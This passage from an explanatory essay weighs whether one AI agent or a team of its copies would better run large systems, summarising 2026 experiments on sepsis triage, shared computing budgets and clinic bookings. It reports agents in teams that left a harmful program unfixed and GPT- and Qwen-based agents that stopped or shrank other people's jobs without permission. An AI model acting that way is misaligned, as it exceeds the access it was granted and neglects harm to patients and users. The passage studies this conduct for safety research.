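AI agents may soon run such systems more directly. The engineer Boris Tane has proposed making them the first to respond when software fails, with instructions to call a human only if they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to building an automatic control system out of what may be the most complex software ever made.

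### Teams that were less careful than one agent

Experiments with AI agents test whether one agent makes better decisions than many. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason.

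In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

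Srinivasan and colleagues compared two arrangements for five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each. In one, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, and all nine were copies of one model with the same overall goals.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a program that recommended news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

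Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they also tried to fix it less often, because the fault lay outside their own part of the work. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

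Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program to make the whole safe.

These results weaken the argument that a world controller could be made of many copies because copies with the same goals would do roughly what the centre would have ordered. Here, the copies behaved differently from a single copy because each had a narrow task. A world controller would resemble the team more than the single agent, since one process could hardly attend to every pump and warehouse. But the success of the safety lead suggests that a world controller could divide the work if some part of it kept responsibility for the whole and authority over it.

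### One agent for everyone

The agents in those teams were all working on the same project. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead tested agents working for different people. It used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared machines that tested their changes before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had a separate agent that could message the others.

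The single agent did better in all four settings. The results for two Claude models in the first three were:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

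In the joint orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in several ways. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission. In the joint orders, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always received the request, but it had seen the request in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. In the rest, it acted on outdated information, as Amazon's first Enactor had. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 percent succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when they reran them unchanged.

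This supports unification, because a single agent sees everyone's needs at once, has no rival agents to override it, and can't leave a decision to somebody else. But good procedures sometimes removed its advantage. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic teams stricter instructions about urgent bookings, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for the single agent. The single agent had not received those instructions, so the comparison favours the teams. Being able to message each other did not always help the teams. In comparable clinic runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 percent of the time when the agents could message each other and 81 percent when they could not. Both kinds of team shared the calendar and patient notes.

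### When the single agent is wrong

Neither study tests the main worry about a world controller, that one agent's mistake could ruin everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's behaviour as the standard for judging the teams, so any mistake it made consistently would have become part of the standard. Paliskara and colleagues measured the single agent against the best possible result, so its mistakes lowered its score. But they mostly compared averages, and, as in the forest model, the arrangement with the best average may carry a small chance of losing nearly everything. Srinivasan and colleagues did look at the worst tenth of runs, but 30 runs without a disaster show only that the chance of one is probably below about 10 percent per run.

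*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to testing shared mistakes. Nine agents chose between services, and at most eight of their requests could succeed. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number as an extra input, while in others each agent received a different one. The same set of numbers was used in both cases, and in two of the models the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Groups with different inputs still wasted less capacity. Agents that reason alike and receive the same input tend to make the same choice, much as ten copies of a controller might all order from one grain reserve. A controller could reduce this problem by giving its copies different information or roles.

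Researchers could test the worry more directly by giving the clinic's single agent a false belief, such as that one doctor was away all week, and giving the same belief to one agent in a team. They could then compare the worst results and how long the error went unnoticed in each arrangement.

Even that test would be far smaller than a planet-wide system. The clinic teams had at most 52 agents, and every run started afresh, so damage never carried over from one run to the next. The single agent could also read every request itself. A superintelligence could read far more, but if it had to divide the world's work among copies, it could have the same problems as the teams. The exact gaps between single agents and teams probably won't hold at that scale, since they already vary greatly between models and tasks.

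The outages are better evidence about large systems than the AI experiments are, but they mostly involved human operators and conventional software. They are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often connected systems fail. The causes of the failures seem more likely to apply to a large AI controller, which could also act on outdated information, have safeguards that work against each other, or overload a system while restarting it. In every outage, though, people or equipment outside the failed system still worked and could help with repairs, so none tests recovery from a failure that affects everything.
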